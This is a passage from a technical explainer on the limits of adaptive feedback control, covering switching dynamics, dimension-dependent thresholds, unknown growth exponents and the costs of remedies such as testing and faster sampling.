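The theorem also assumes that f never changes, so old readings stay useful. After a model mismatch, the controller has to discard them when the alarm is raised and start learning from whatever state the old controller has reached. The theorem therefore covers the learning after an alarm but not the detection delay before it.

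Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, describes a result for dynamics that keep changing. In the simplest case, x' = Ax + u + w, and the growth factor A switches between A₁ and A₂ with probability p at every step. The controller knows both values but can't observe the switches directly. It can keep the average of x² bounded if and only if

(A₂ − A₁)²·p(1 − p) < 1.

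If A switches between 1.5 and −1.5, this condition fails when p is between about 0.13 (one switch in eight steps) and 0.87. Above 0.87, the switches are regular enough to predict. The controller may have an almost perfect estimate of A's current value, but it has to choose each input before it can detect whether A has just switched.

### More state variables leave less to gain from learning

Liu (2026) proves in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* that an exact threshold Γ_d exists for machines with any number d of state variables. L is defined as before, with distances measured in d dimensions.

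| State variables d | Threshold Γ_d |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3/2 + √2, about 2.91 |
| 2 | between 1.4 and 2.91 |
| 100 | above 1 and below 1.141 |
| 1,000 | above 1 and below 1.01975 |

The threshold never rises as the dimension d grows, and for large d it is approximately 1 + (log d)/(2d). On a line, the state can only escape to the left or right, past states it has already visited, but in many dimensions it can keep moving in new directions where no earlier reading is close enough to help.

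If L is below 1, the controller doesn't need to learn. It can apply a constant input that would hold the starting state in place, and the distance from that state is then multiplied by about L at every step, apart from a bounded error. In a thousand dimensions, the best possible learning controller can therefore handle less than 2 per cent more uncertainty than one that never learns.

Liu proves the guarantee up to 1.4 for two variables with an explicit nearest-neighbour controller, which steers back towards the starting state. The proof that some controller works up to Γ_d treats the problem as a game and shows that a winning strategy exists, but it doesn't provide a practical way to compute one. At or above Γ_d, the adversary can win without any disturbance.

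Two features of Liu's model limit how far it applies to real machines. The controller can push every state variable directly, but most machines have fewer actuators than state variables, which makes them harder to control. However, the model lets f be any function that is not too steep, whereas engineers usually know the form of a machine's equations and lack only a few numbers.

### When the growth rate itself is unknown

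Knowing the form of the equations helps a great deal. Suppose that

y' = a·|y|^b + u + w for positive y, with the sign reversed for negative y.

If the exponent b is at most 1, adaptive control can handle any unknown coefficient a. For larger b, the uncontrolled state grows faster than exponentially, because each step raises it to the power b. Guo's survey puts the threshold for stabilisation at b = 4 when the controller knows b but not a and the disturbance is Gaussian. Below 4, a controller that estimates a by least squares stabilises the plant. At 4 or above, the state has a positive probability of growing without bound whatever the controller does, even though the noise is random rather than adversarial. *On Robust Stability of Discrete-Time Adaptive Nonlinear Control*, by Li and Xie, proves the same threshold for bounded disturbances.

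The threshold comes from the way estimation errors grow. A reading at state y_{t−1} determines a to within about W/|y_{t−1}|^b, where W is the size of the disturbance. At the next state, that error amounts to W·(|y_t|/|y_{t−1}|)^b, which is about how far the controller misses its target. With l for the logarithm of |y|, and leaving out constants,

l_{t+1} = b·(l_t − l_{t−1}).

For l to grow by a factor of z at every step, b must equal z²/(z − 1). The minimum of this expression is 4, at z = 2, so if b is below 4, the growth has to stop.

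Further unknowns lower the threshold. *A New Critical Case for Adaptive Nonlinear Stabilization* (Li and Guo) multiplies the input by an unknown coefficient. The coefficient's range excludes zero, so the input may be stronger or weaker than expected but never acts in the wrong direction. *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* (Liu, 2026) instead makes both a and b unknown.

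| What the controller doesn't know | Next logarithm l_{t+1} | Threshold for b |
|---|---|---|
| a | b·(l_t − l_{t−1}) | 4 |
| a and the strength of the input | (b + 1)·(l_t − l_{t−1}) | 3 |
| a and b | b·(l_t − l_{t−2}) | 3√3/2, about 2.60 |

In the last case, the controller needs readings at two different states, because at any single state a higher value of a looks the same as a higher value of b. The reading from the earlier, smaller state is less accurate, which is why l_{t−2} appears in the formula.

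For example, suppose b is 3 and the state has gone from 10 to 100 to 10,000. If the controller knows b, the formula gives a million for each of the next two states, and the state then falls. If it doesn't know b, the formula gives a billion, then 10²¹, then 10⁵¹.

Liu's controller applies no input until the state exceeds 2W. It then keeps every pair of a and b that fits the readings, selects the pairs with the largest b, and cancels the midpoint of their predictions. Above 2.60, Liu constructs an escape by switching between pairs that agree at the previous state but differ at the current one. The switches get smaller as the pairs converge to one fixed pair, and a disturbance of at most a quarter of W hides the difference.

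The threshold depends on whether the possible values of b form a continuous range, however narrow. Some controller can stabilise the plant if b is either 2.9 or 3.1, but none can if b can be anything between 2.9 and 3.1. A controller can eventually rule out the wrong value on a finite list, but a continuous range always contains candidates too close to the true value to rule out in time.

Liu's practical example is a body moving through a fluid damper, whose resisting force is proportional to a power of the speed. When the equation is sampled at fixed intervals, the threshold on this power is again 2.60. However, a real damper slows the body, so with no input its speed stays bounded whatever the power. The unbounded growth comes from the sampled approximation, which holds the force constant over each interval and so becomes inaccurate at high speed.

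### What the remaining remedies cost

A designer can reduce the uncertainty before the machine runs. Tests can measure part of f, reduce a range of exponents to a short list, or confirm which way a motor turns. Testing takes time and equipment, and a narrower set of models is more likely to leave out the true one. A later fault can also make the test results wrong, for example if a repair reverses the motor's wiring.

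Slower growth also helps. In the unknown-sign plant, reducing the growth factor from 1.5 to 1.2 raises the limit for a safe first input from 0.67 to 0.83, and a flipped sign then multiplies the state by 2.4 instead of 3. Reducing the growth may require a heavier or slower machine.

Sampling more often reduces the growth per step without changing the plant. Guo gives limits for a continuous plant dx/dt = f(x) + u with |f(x)| ≤ L|x| + c, where L is a growth rate, sampled every h seconds. Some controller can stabilise every such plant if Lh is below log 4, or about 1.39, and no controller can if Lh is above 7.53. For a growth rate of 2 per second, a sampling period under 0.69 seconds is short enough and one over 3.8 seconds is too long. Guo leaves open what happens in between.

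Faster sampling needs faster sensors and computers, and it helps only if the alarm and the switch also come sooner. Otherwise, it can make the state grow more. If the controller of the unknown-sign plant runs twice as often, the growth factor per step falls to about 1.22, and a flipped sign multiplies the state by 2.45 per step. Over one old period, the state then grows by a factor of 6 instead of 3, because the controller pushes the wrong way twice.

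The third remedy is to operate only where the system can stay safe under every candidate model until it has identified the right one. This permanently excludes part of the operating range. For the unknown-sign plant, it excludes two thirds of the safe set even with a delay of one step.

Such a region exists only if the disturbance is small enough. If a flip begins at the edge of normal operation, the state can reach 4, 13, 40 and 121 times the disturbance bound after one, two, three and four steps. The bound can therefore be at most 0.25 for a delay of one step, 0.077 for two, 0.025 for three and 0.008 for four.
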